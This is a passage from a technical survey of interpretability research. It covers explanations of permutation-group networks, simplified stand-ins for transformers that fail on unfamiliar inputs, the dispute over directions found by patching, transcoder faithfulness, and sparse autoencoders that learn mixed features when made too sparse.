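The argument depends on all the neurons using the same numbers. In the table, only the neuron for "1 goes to 2" penalises 231. If that neuron alone used −2, 0 and 2 instead, its values would still be constant on the same cosets and cancel in the same cases, and it would still belong to the standard representation. But it would no longer fire for these inputs, so 231 would tie with the correct answer. The network could no longer identify the product, even though all nine neurons would still fit the coset and representation patterns.

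Wu and colleagues proved that if one neuron's table of values for x or y belongs to one irreducible representation and is constant on cosets, it must come from a set of shuffled vectors. For a single table, their account is therefore equivalent to the two earlier observations combined. It also describes how the tables fit together: the shared vector a, the presence of every pair, and the link between a neuron's input and output weights.

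It also offers a reason why networks prefer the standard representation to sign-standard. The smallest set of vectors has 5 members for standard and 10 for sign-standard, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for standard and 100 for sign-standard. Wu and colleagues report that the order of set sizes matches how often networks learn each representation. The match may be looser, since Chughtai and colleagues describe sign-standard and the two five-dimensional representations as about equally common, although their smallest sets have 10, 6 and 12 vectors respectively. A complete circuit for 12 vectors would need 144 neurons, one for each pair, but only 128 are available.

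### A test on 100 networks

To turn the explanation into a proof, Wu and colleagues build an idealised network that follows it exactly. In this network, an answer's score depends only on how the answer differs from the correct one. The correct answer therefore leads by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs, and one run of the idealised network is enough to calculate that margin. For each pair, the program then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be right for that pair.

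They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects, each with a training set about 40% the size of the full set of pairs. Checking every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and showed a mean accuracy of 100%. The proof from the fuller account took 0.75 seconds on average and guaranteed a mean accuracy of 50.4%. Its guarantees were close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. The proof from the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network.

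The threefold saving does not count the time needed to find the explanation. An automated procedure labelled the neurons. Because one of its steps was fragile, the researchers ran it several times per network and kept the labels that gave the best guarantee. The guarantee is valid whichever labels they use. The saving should grow roughly in proportion to the size of the group.

The failures led Wu and colleagues to networks they did not understand. In some, the vector a differed between neurons, so the argument for a constant lead did not apply. These networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with a sample of its terms, as networks for modular addition seem to do.

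One or both of these problems affected 45 of the 100 networks. The other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%, the 45 affected networks contributed almost nothing to the overall average. All 100 networks fitted both earlier descriptions of single neurons, so checking either one would not have revealed that almost half of the networks worked differently. The fuller account also failed to fit 48% of networks trained on the permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five.

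The 0% guarantee is much weaker evidence against the coset account than the high guarantees are for the fuller account. The coset proof found a positive lead for its idealised network, but its bound on the difference from the real network was far larger than that lead. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no formal rule governs how to turn the coset account into a proof, and that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions in doing so. They tried to help the coset proof by training networks without a bias, but the guarantee was still 0%. They also designed both proofs and had a stake in the result. A better proof based on cosets might guarantee more, although it would have to add the missing facts about how neurons combine.

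### Why interventions had not settled the question

Stander and colleagues had already tested the coset account with causal interventions, in which researchers change part of a network and check whether the effect matches an explanation's prediction. For example, reversing the sign of the values for x alone should stop the two sides from cancelling, while reversing both signs should do no harm. The results matched these predictions. Replacing each neuron's max(0, s) with the absolute value |s| even reduced the loss. They called this very strange and said the matrix account does not predict it.

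Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, where the result wraps around to 0 after 52. The group of numbers modulo 53 has a prime number of elements, so its only subgroups are the whole group and the one that contains just 0. These subgroups give no useful cosets, so a network cannot use the coset algorithm here.

| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations of five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
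|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the tables for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign for x only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use absolute values | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The interventions had the same kind of effect on both tasks, so their success on permutations did not show that those networks used cosets. A successful prediction supports an explanation only to the extent that rival explanations predict a different result. Failed predictions would still have counted against the coset explanation.

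The fuller account also explains the result of replacing max(0, s) with |s|. Since max(0, s) = s/2 + |s|/2 and the s terms cancel across the circuit, only the |s| terms affect the answer. The replacement therefore roughly doubles the scores, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

### True of each neuron, incomplete for the network

Both earlier accounts were simpler than the one that replaced them, and both described real patterns. The error was treating a pattern in single neurons as an explanation of the whole computation. More data of the same kind would not have corrected this error, because nearly every neuron in hundreds of networks fitted the pattern.

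The more detailed explanation made the proof shorter than checking every input, because claims such as the existence of a shared vector *a* left less for the program to check. Judging the explanations by length alone would have favoured those without these claims.

The failed prediction about dimensions shows a related problem with parsimony. Chughtai and colleagues chose a reasonable measure of simplicity before anyone knew how the circuit worked. The number of neurons in a complete circuit seems a better measure, but calculating it requires knowing the mechanism first.

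### Work since 2024

Modular addition has had a similar dispute. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that studies repeatedly find networks arranging the numbers in a circle. But researchers had described two ways of using the circle, a "clock" that adds the angles of the two inputs and a "pizza" that averages their positions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both carry out the same abstract algorithm, based on "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that a neuron treats almost alike.

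For example, a neuron may respond to a number k according to a wave that completes 11 cycles as k runs from 0 to 66. From 0 to 6, the wave completes 66/67 of a cycle, so the neuron responds similarly to 0, 6 and 12. These numbers form an approximate coset, although the integers mod 67 have no useful exact cosets because 67 is prime. When McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks with one to four layers, accuracy usually stayed the same.

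McCracken and colleagues favor the coset explanation over the matrix explanation and conjecture that it holds for every group, but their evidence does not distinguish the two well. Their definition allows an approximate coset of almost any size, and a single wave is always positive on one unbroken stretch of the reordered circle, so any neuron that follows a wave will fire on an approximate coset. These waves are also the entries of the matrices that represent modular addition. They tested only modular addition and left most other groups to future work.

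Their results do provide another case in which networks don't usually learn the simplest solution. One frequency is enough to add correctly modulo 113, but trained networks rarely use just one. With one frequency, the correct answer would outscore the next-best answer by only about 0.15% of its own score. They prove that six randomly chosen frequencies raise this margin to more than 10% with a probability of at least 90%.

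*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also treats the clock and the pizza as versions of one computation, a map from pairs of angles to their sum. The pairs of angles form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and the sums form a circle. This describes what both kinds of network approximate, but explaining how they do it differently requires a more detailed account.

More recent work derives the patterns from training. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) studies networks that compose a whole sequence of elements, and shows that they learn a group's representations greedily, in order of importance. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation, or to one and its mirror image. They also prove that the neuron's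 input and output weights align in the way Wu and colleagues observed. The theorem covers networks that square their inputs instead of discarding negative values, train on every pair and start with very small scores. It uses an approximation to the usual loss.

For groups in which order does not matter, such as modular addition, He and colleagues also explain how the neurons combine. In a wide network, apart from a constant, the correct answer scores 2 and twice each input scores 1. For 3 + 5 modulo 15, 8 scores 2 while 6 and 10 each score 1, so the network correctly answers 8. For permutations, they confirm only by experiment that the combined network gives the right answers.

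The theorem therefore supports the matrix account's description of single neurons, but it does not establish the fuller account's claim that the learned vectors form a finite set that permutations shuffle, which produces exact cosets. In modular addition, the corresponding angles spread evenly around the circle instead.

He and colleagues also found that neurons in wide networks for the permutations of four objects settled more often on high-dimensional representations, even though low-dimensional ones can achieve a higher value of the quantity that training maximises. This is probably because a representation with more dimensions has a larger share of the random starting weights, which gives it an early advantage. The number of neurons in a complete circuit may therefore predict what narrow networks learn, but not what all networks learn.

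## Simplified stand-ins for transformers that fail on new kinds of input

Researchers could check explanations of permutation networks on all 14,400 pairs of inputs, but language models have far too many possible inputs for that. Many studies therefore examine a simplified copy of a model and assume that their findings also hold for the original. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024, first posted in 2023) tested this assumption on inputs unlike those used to make the copies.

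### Two ways to simplify an attention head

An attention head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can attend to. It scores each position by multiplying the query and the key entry by entry and adding up the products. Friedman and colleagues collected queries and keys from 1,000 training sequences and simplified them in two ways:

- **Dimensionality reduction** finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The copy keeps each vector's components along the top k directions and sets the rest to zero.
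- **Clustering** sorts the vectors into k groups of similar ones. The copy replaces each vector with the average of the nearest group.

Either method can discard a small component that determines the network's output. Suppose a network represents each input by two numbers, a and b, and outputs "yes" if a + 20b is positive. In the sample, a is 10 or −10 equally often. For 99% of inputs b is 0, and for the rest it is 1 or −1, independently of a. Because a accounts for 99.99% of the variance, a copy with one direction keeps a and drops b. This copy matches the network on 99.5% of the sample, but on new inputs where b is always 1 or −1, the two agree only half the time. Clustering the inputs into two groups, with averages of about (10, 0) and (−10, 0), has the same result.

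### Balanced brackets

The main experiments used Dyck languages, which consist of balanced sequences of brackets such as ([])[]. The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network must find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. Friedman and colleagues scored only predictions of closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their matching opening brackets.

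They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. The first head helps work out how deeply each position is nested, and the second uses this depth to find the matching bracket. The researchers simplified only the second head. Besides the two methods above, they tried one-hot attention, which gives all the weight to the position with the highest score and requires no data.

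Some test sentences had the same pattern of opening and closing brackets as a training sentence but different bracket types. Others had new patterns, and a third set had brackets nested up to 20 levels deep.

| Test sentences | Accuracy of the original | Few directions or clusters | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns | 100% | Nearly 100% agreement with the original, even with four of 32 directions | Close agreement |
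| New patterns | Nearly 100% | Much less agreement, and more errors than the original | Close agreement |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Less agreement, and more errors than the original | Slightly more accurate than the original |

A copy with eight directions failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. It reproduced many of the original's mistakes at shallower depths, but not those beyond depth ten. The strongest directions record coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which is often enough for short, familiar sentences. On new patterns, the copies tended to attend to a position an even number of places too early.

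An ordinary held-out sample would have revealed the failure on new patterns. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh sentences from the training distribution, nearly all had new patterns, and the results were almost the same as for long sentences with new patterns. Such a sample would not have revealed the problem with one-hot attention, which differed noticeably from the original only on deeper nesting.

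### When the copy does better than the original

A simplified copy that outperforms the original model is as misleading as one that does worse, because both predict the original's behavior incorrectly. In deeply nested sentences, the original often gives the correct bracket the highest attention score but also gives some weight to other brackets, which can lead to a wrong answer. One-hot attention puts all the weight on the highest-scoring bracket, so the copy avoids this error.

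Someone who studied only the one-hot copy would correctly conclude that the head looks for the matching bracket, but would overestimate how reliably the network finds it. This could be the more dangerous mistake for a user who wants to know when the network will fail. One-hot attention suits the task because only one bracket is ever relevant, so the simplification makes the copy closer to a correct algorithm than the network is.

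### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues also trained transformers with four layers and 16 heads to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's on characters that the original got right. The two agreed more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data.

The difference was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. With one head reduced from 64 directions to 16, agreement on these words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. This head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps copy what came next. The difference was smaller for spaces and keywords, probably because nearby text is often enough to predict them.

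Java functions with deeper nesting showed no visible gap, perhaps because other features of human-written code help predict the brackets. In a separate task that turns instructions into commands, the copies worked just as well on new combinations with the verb "jump" but slightly worse on longer sequences. Fitting the copies to more varied data might close some gaps, but Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can matter for new inputs and still account for little variance.

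### Directions that seem to carry a concept

A related dispute concerns attempts to locate a concept in a single direction of a network's activations. To test a direction, researchers run the network on one input but replace the activation's component along that direction with its value from another input. If the output changes as though the concept had changed, they conclude that the direction represents the concept. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction to produce this effect.

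Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can instead create a pathway that the network does not normally use. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and outputs 2h2 + h3, which equals x. The output does not depend on h1, and h2 is always 0, so the input normally reaches the output only through h3. A patch along the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run on x = 5 into a run on x = 1 copies the sum of h1 and h2 from the x = 5 run but keeps their difference from the x = 1 run. This changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, as if this direction normally carried the input.

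They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, which had to complete sentences with the right one of two names. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John then hands someone a drink, the sentence should end with "Mary". The patches were meant to make the model score the wrong name higher. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead, where 100% means the two names tied on average. An MLP layer is a block of neurons between attention layers, and the residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

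| Location | Whole activation | Learned direction | Only the part of the direction that the next step can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the learned direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, although patching the whole layer had almost none. Most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that does not affect the next step. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion, but they accepted the direction in the residual stream as genuine.

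Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the definition also classifies good explanations as illusions, including h3 in the toy network. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). In their calculation, patching with (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8, while patching with the full direction raises it to 5. The first increase is only 20% of the second, so h3 would count as an illusion.

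This calculation is flawed because a patch along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. With the correct length, the output is 5, so h3 passes the test. But (1, 1, 0) then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The toy network therefore can't settle the dispute, and Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating its hidden layer gives the "illusory" direction the role of h3.

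The broader objection is stronger, because activations naturally vary in ways that later steps ignore, so a direction can be useful even if part of it has no effect. Wu and colleagues think the disputed cases reflect how networks spread information across neurons. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the patch in the MLP layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a reduction of nearly half still matters, since several components contribute to the answer.

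*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) largely explains why a part can have more effect than the whole. It proves that the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of patching everything. If the whole MLP layer contributes −8% and one direction contributes 46.7%, the rest must contribute about −55%. A training objective that rewards larger effects will favour directions whose effect the rest of the activation normally cancels.

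In one small language model, a direction trained this way changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. This result supports the warning that a successful patch is weak evidence, whether or not "illusion" is the right word. It also suggests patching the whole activation, in addition to the direction, as a simple check.

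### Replacing the layers of larger models

Friedman and colleagues changed one attention head in a small network. Researchers now study larger models with transcoders, networks trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using a few learned features at a time. *Circuit Tracing* uses transcoders to build a replacement model and draw attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another and the output on a particular prompt.

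To draw a graph for a prompt, researchers keep the original's attention patterns and add a correction for the remaining error at each layer. These corrections make the replacement match the original exactly on that prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that without them, the two models' top predictions agree on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text.

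One reason is that accurate copies of separate layers may not work well together. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that transcoders changed the model's output much more than simplified versions of the model's own neurons did, even with similar error per layer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that a faithful replacement should do about equally well whether each layer receives the original's activations or the replacement's own, which include errors from earlier layers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) is more encouraging, since its replacements stay coherent for thousands of tokens. However, these adapters describe how a reasoning model differs from its base model, which is probably easier than describing every MLP layer from scratch.

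Training transcoders to use few features can also favour a false mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained one to imitate a function that takes the absolute value of each input separately. When 5% of the training data consisted of one repeated input with three active values, the transcoder learned a feature for that whole input, which let it use one feature instead of three. The original function treats that input like any other. Olah warns that such mechanisms may behave differently on new data, and describes the results as preliminary.

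*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a similar problem with transcoders whose features can write to several layers. The researchers built a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) in two steps. The transcoder reproduced the output for all 16 combinations of +1 and −1 inputs, but it used a one-step lookup table that skipped the intermediate results. Its training penalised active features but added almost no penalty when one feature wrote to more layers. A reader suggested testing other input values, which might show where the two mechanisms diverge, but the researchers had not tried this.

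### Tests on unfamiliar text

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested transcoders and sparse autoencoders on three kinds of unfamiliar text: web pages from after the model's training, financial filings, and prompts designed to cause false answers. Both methods rewrite a layer's activations using learned features. As with dimensionality reduction, these features mainly cover directions that were active in the training data, and new text can make other directions important.

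Their repair adjusts the features using about 2,000 activations from the new text. For GPT-2 on the prompts designed to cause false answers, substituting the original transcoder's output changed the model's prediction error by 0.047, compared with 0.001 after the repair. For Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, the repair only reduced the change from 0.065 to 0.060. The main results don't include scores on familiar text, so they don't show how much worse the original transcoders performed on the new text.

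The explanation in terms of directions is also incomplete. Lim and colleagues found that rotating the features to line up with the new directions removed all the measured misalignment but made the explanations less faithful. On GPT-2, the effect of removing the most important features fell from 0.74 to 0.44. It rose to 0.96 only when they also refitted the features to the new activations.

Other methods have similar difficulties. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits found on 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant; in 43 both did, and in 7 neither did. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simple classifiers trained on a model's activations generally performed better on altered text than classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features.

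An explanation can still be useful on unfamiliar inputs if researchers check whether it applies to each one. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used DAS to locate the variables that Llama-3-8B-Instruct relied on when it answered familiar prompts correctly. For each new prompt, they copied those variables into runs on familiar prompts and checked whether the outputs changed as the explanation predicted. If the outputs did not, the model's answer to the new prompt was probably wrong.

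Huang and colleagues' method predicted errors best in 8 of 10 unfamiliar settings. When they changed the language of the names in the sentence-completion task, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Their method scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect one 99.7% of the time, compared with 77% for the model's own confidence. The method had no clear advantage on familiar multiple-choice exam questions, where researchers know much less about how the model finds the answer.

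## Sparse autoencoders that learn wrong features when made too sparse

A sparse autoencoder can learn the wrong features if it is limited to using too few at a time. Under that limit, a wrong set of features can reproduce the training data more accurately than the right set.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activation x. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and x is roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts present. For the word "Canada", the concepts might include "country", "North America" and "starts with C". A layer can represent many more concepts than it has neurons by using nearly perpendicular directions, which researchers call superposition. This would explain why single neurons often seem to respond to unrelated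 things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023).

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions by learning a dictionary of them. It computes

a = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

The encoder W_enc gives each dictionary entry a strength, and σ sets most of the strengths to zero. The decoder W_dec then adds up the directions of the remaining entries in proportion to their strengths, and b_enc and b_dec are constant shifts. Training minimises

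‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a penalty on active entries),

usually with a small extra term that revives entries that have stopped firing. Some versions set L0, the average number of active entries per input, directly instead of using a penalty. One of these, BatchTopK, keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of inputs, so L0 can even be a fraction.

Researchers took sparsity as a sign of correctness because only a few concepts should be present at any one token. They usually compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the one with the lower error at the same L0. In doing so, they treat L0 as a setting with no correct value.

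### Toy models with known features

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this practice on artificial activations. They built the activations from perpendicular features they chose, so they knew what a correct dictionary would contain.

The smallest test used five features, each active 40% of the time, so an average of 2 were active at once (the true L0). One feature, A, tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Another, initialized at the correct solution but trained with an L0 of 1.8, moved away from it, and its entries for the other four features each picked up some of A's direction. When A tended to be absent if the others were present, those entries picked up a negative amount of A's direction instead. Features did not mix when they were uncorrelated.

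Negative correlations are very common in language because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a learned feature for French poetry might therefore contain a meaningless negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature.

The larger test had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. Training with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every dictionary entry was a mixture of features, and the entries for common features were especially bad. Yet this dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88, so anyone choosing between them on a plot of error against L0 would reject the correct one.

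Too high an L0 also causes mixing. With an L0 of 18, some entries were mixtures, although many were still correct. When more entries can fire than there are features present, there is probably more than one way to rebuild an input, so the autoencoder can reach a low error without learning the true directions. But training recovered more easily from an L0 that was too high than from one that was too low. Lowering it from 20 to 11 during training led to the correct features, while raising it from 2 to 11 left many entries wrong.

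### Why training leaves the correct answer

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that if some inputs have more active features than the autoencoder may use, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error. Some arbitrarily small change to the dictionary reduces the error, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. The theorem covers perpendicular features and autoencoders that have no biases, use the same directions for encoding and decoding, and keep a fixed number of entries per input.

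An example with two features shows the argument. Suppose that only one dictionary entry may fire, and that feature A has strength 2 and feature B has strength 1 whenever they are active. If both are active, the correct dictionary uses its entry for A and loses B, for a squared error of 1. Now suppose the entry for A is tilted slightly towards B, so that it points along A + εB, rescaled to length 1.

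| Tilt ε | Error when A and B are active | Error when only A is active |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.9603 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 0.634 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |

A small tilt reduces the error when A and B occur together by an amount roughly proportional to ε, and increases it when A occurs alone by an amount roughly proportional to ε². A tilt of 0.1 lowers the total error if A occurs alone up to about nine times as often as it occurs with B. For a tilt of 0.01, the limit is about 99 times. However rarely the two features occur together, a small enough tilt lowers the total error.

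The theorem does not fully explain the experiments. In its setting, the change that helps is always a positive tilt, even if the features are uncorrelated. In the experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that the proof also covers the negative case, but the slope it derives depends on the product of two positive strengths, so the slope cannot change sign. Biases probably account for the difference. A bias can supply a missing feature's average amount, so the other entries only have to capture the variation around that average, and the direction of that variation depends on the correlation.

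### Absorption and hedging

Chanin described two related problems in earlier papers. The first, feature absorption (2024), occurs when one feature implies another. For example, suppose "dog" never occurs without "animal", and both have strength 1. The correct dictionary needs two entries to represent a dog. A dictionary with one entry for "animal" and another for "animal plus dog" needs only one, and it also reconstructs every input exactly. Its lower L0 makes it look better on the usual plot of error against L0. But its "animal" entry does not fire on dogs, so a user who treats that entry as an animal detector would be wrong about dogs.

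The second, feature hedging (2025), occurs when the dictionary has fewer entries than there are features, so entries mix correlated features to cover more of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their result as a form of hedging caused by too few active entries instead of too few entries overall. Both causes can occur together. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 25 entries on the 50-feature data, the dictionaries with the least mixed entries had an L0 near 7.6, the true L0 of the 25 most common features, but even their entries were partly mixed.

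### Evidence from language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the evidence from these models is indirect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 32,768 entries at a range of L0 values on two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They evaluated the dictionaries on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a simple classifier can detect a labelled concept from a few dictionary entries. In both models, performance peaked at an L0 of around 200.

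Most public autoencoders on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring them, that had a known L0 had one below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most autoencoders in use are too sparse. Their conclusion is plausible but partly an extrapolation, because the public autoencoders cover different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and the toy experiments suggest that smaller dictionaries need a lower L0.

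They also propose a diagnostic that needs no labelled concepts. It is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of dictionary directions d_1, …, d_h:

c_dec = [2 / (h(h − 1))] × Σ_{i<j} |cos(d_i, d_j)|.

If many entries pick up the same extra feature, they point in more similar directions. For example, if every entry in a dictionary of perpendicular directions gains a component of 0.3 along one shared feature, c_dec rises from 0 to 0.09. In the 50-feature toy model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0. It also had a clear minimum in Llama, but in layer 5 of Gemma it rose sharply when L0 was too low and was almost flat over a wide range above that. In both Llama and Gemma, probing worked best at an L0 just above the range where c_dec rose sharply.

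Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the diagnostic mainly for ruling out values of L0 that are clearly wrong, and advise using it alongside probing where possible. The diagnostic requires training autoencoders at many values of L0. An automatic search for the minimum worked well in toy models but needed a lot of manual tuning in language models. There may also be no single correct L0, since in Gemma a value of 750 seemed too high for some entries and too low for others.

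A low c_dec does not prove that a dictionary is correct. If the true features are A and B, a dictionary with entries A + B and A − B mixes them completely, but the entries are perpendicular, so c_dec is 0. All of this also assumes that each concept is a single direction, but other researchers have found concepts represented in a circle.

### Counting bits instead of entries

L0 is a crude measure of simplicity because it ignores the size of the dictionary. Naming one entry out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, while naming one out of 1,024 takes 10. Not counting the entries' strengths, an explanation with 50 entries from the large dictionary therefore takes 750 bits, while one with 60 entries from the small dictionary takes only 600.

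Ayonrinde and two colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 to choose autoencoders by description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the activations. Learning theory also uses description length to balance fit against simplicity. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the method compares only autoencoders with nearly equal reconstruction error. It can't choose L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because changing L0 also changes the error.

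Minimizing description length does not prevent absorption. If the dictionary has entries for "animal" and "animal plus dog" rather than "animal" and "dog", a dog can be described with one entry instead of two. The description is shorter, but the "animal" entry is misleading because it is not used for dogs. Measuring simplicity more carefully would favor this mistake more strongly.

### Controlling false discoveries

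A dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will also contain some that match a given concept by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study that demonstrated the same problem. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of spots tested, it found some in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

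Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical correction called knockoffs. For each dictionary entry, the method generates a fake entry with the same pattern of correlations but no additional information about the label. A classifier then receives both sets, and each real entry gets the score

W = |weight of the real entry| − |weight of its fake|.

For an irrelevant entry, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of entries below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones are above t, and the method chooses the lowest threshold t at which

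(1 + number of entries with W ≤ −t) / (number of entries with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

This keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below q. Enkhbayar applied it to the 512 most active of 32,768 entries for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 film reviews labelled as positive or negative. With q = 0.1, it selected 129 entries.

The guarantee requires fake entries that match the joint distribution of the real ones. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which poorly matches dictionary entries that are often exactly zero. One of the highest-scoring entries, for example, was active on only 5% of the reviews. The 10% limit has therefore not been shown to hold in this experiment.

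The method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so it also doesn't follow that the other 75% of the entries carry no relevant signal. Enkhbayar calls entries with negative scores misleading, but irrelevant entries get such scores by chance, and the method depends on this. Passing the test shows only that an entry adds information about the label, so an entry that mixes "praise" with an unrelated feature could pass.

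### When one direction dominates

Another way to test a dictionary is to train it again and see whether the same features reappear. Delisle and Tan did this for ten language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They ranked the features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one, and counted a feature as matched if another run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

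They traced the problem to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at certain tokens. In the layers studied, these put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, called PC1. An autoencoder can rebuild this direction in many ways. For example, it can produce (10, 0) from one entry, (1, 0), with strength 10, or from two entries, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), with strength 8⅓ each, whose vertical parts cancel. Removing either of the two entries breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so both seem important, but another run may use different pairs.

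Limiting the number of active entries does not prevent this if both solutions fit within the limit. Penalizing total strength discourages it, because the pair has a total strength of 16⅔ and the single entry has 10. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside PC1 hardly changed.

The dominant direction also makes reconstruction scores misleading. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. The reported error is approximately

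total error ≈ (1 − w) × error outside PC1,

where w is the share of variance along PC1. In this model w is about 0.999, so the total error was roughly 890 times smaller than the error on everything else.

Delisle and Tan's main repair removes PC1 before training and adds it back to the output. In the affected models, between 4% and 39.5% of top features reappeared without the repair, and between 73% and 99.5% with it. For an existing dictionary, excluding features partly aligned with PC1 from the ranking worked about as well. Two Gemma-2 models did not have the problem, and several public dictionaries largely avoid it by normalising the activations.

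Removing PC1 improves the feature ranking more than it improves the dictionary. Even with PC1 removed, only 44% to 68% of all features were shared between runs. Reproducibility is also a limited test of correctness, because an L0 that is too low creates the same pressure to mix correlated features in every run.

### Returning to single neurons

If dictionaries depend this much on how researchers train them, one alternative is to interpret the network's own neurons. Neurons had seemed much less interpretable than dictionary features in Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model, where a rater scored the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability and the median feature 12.

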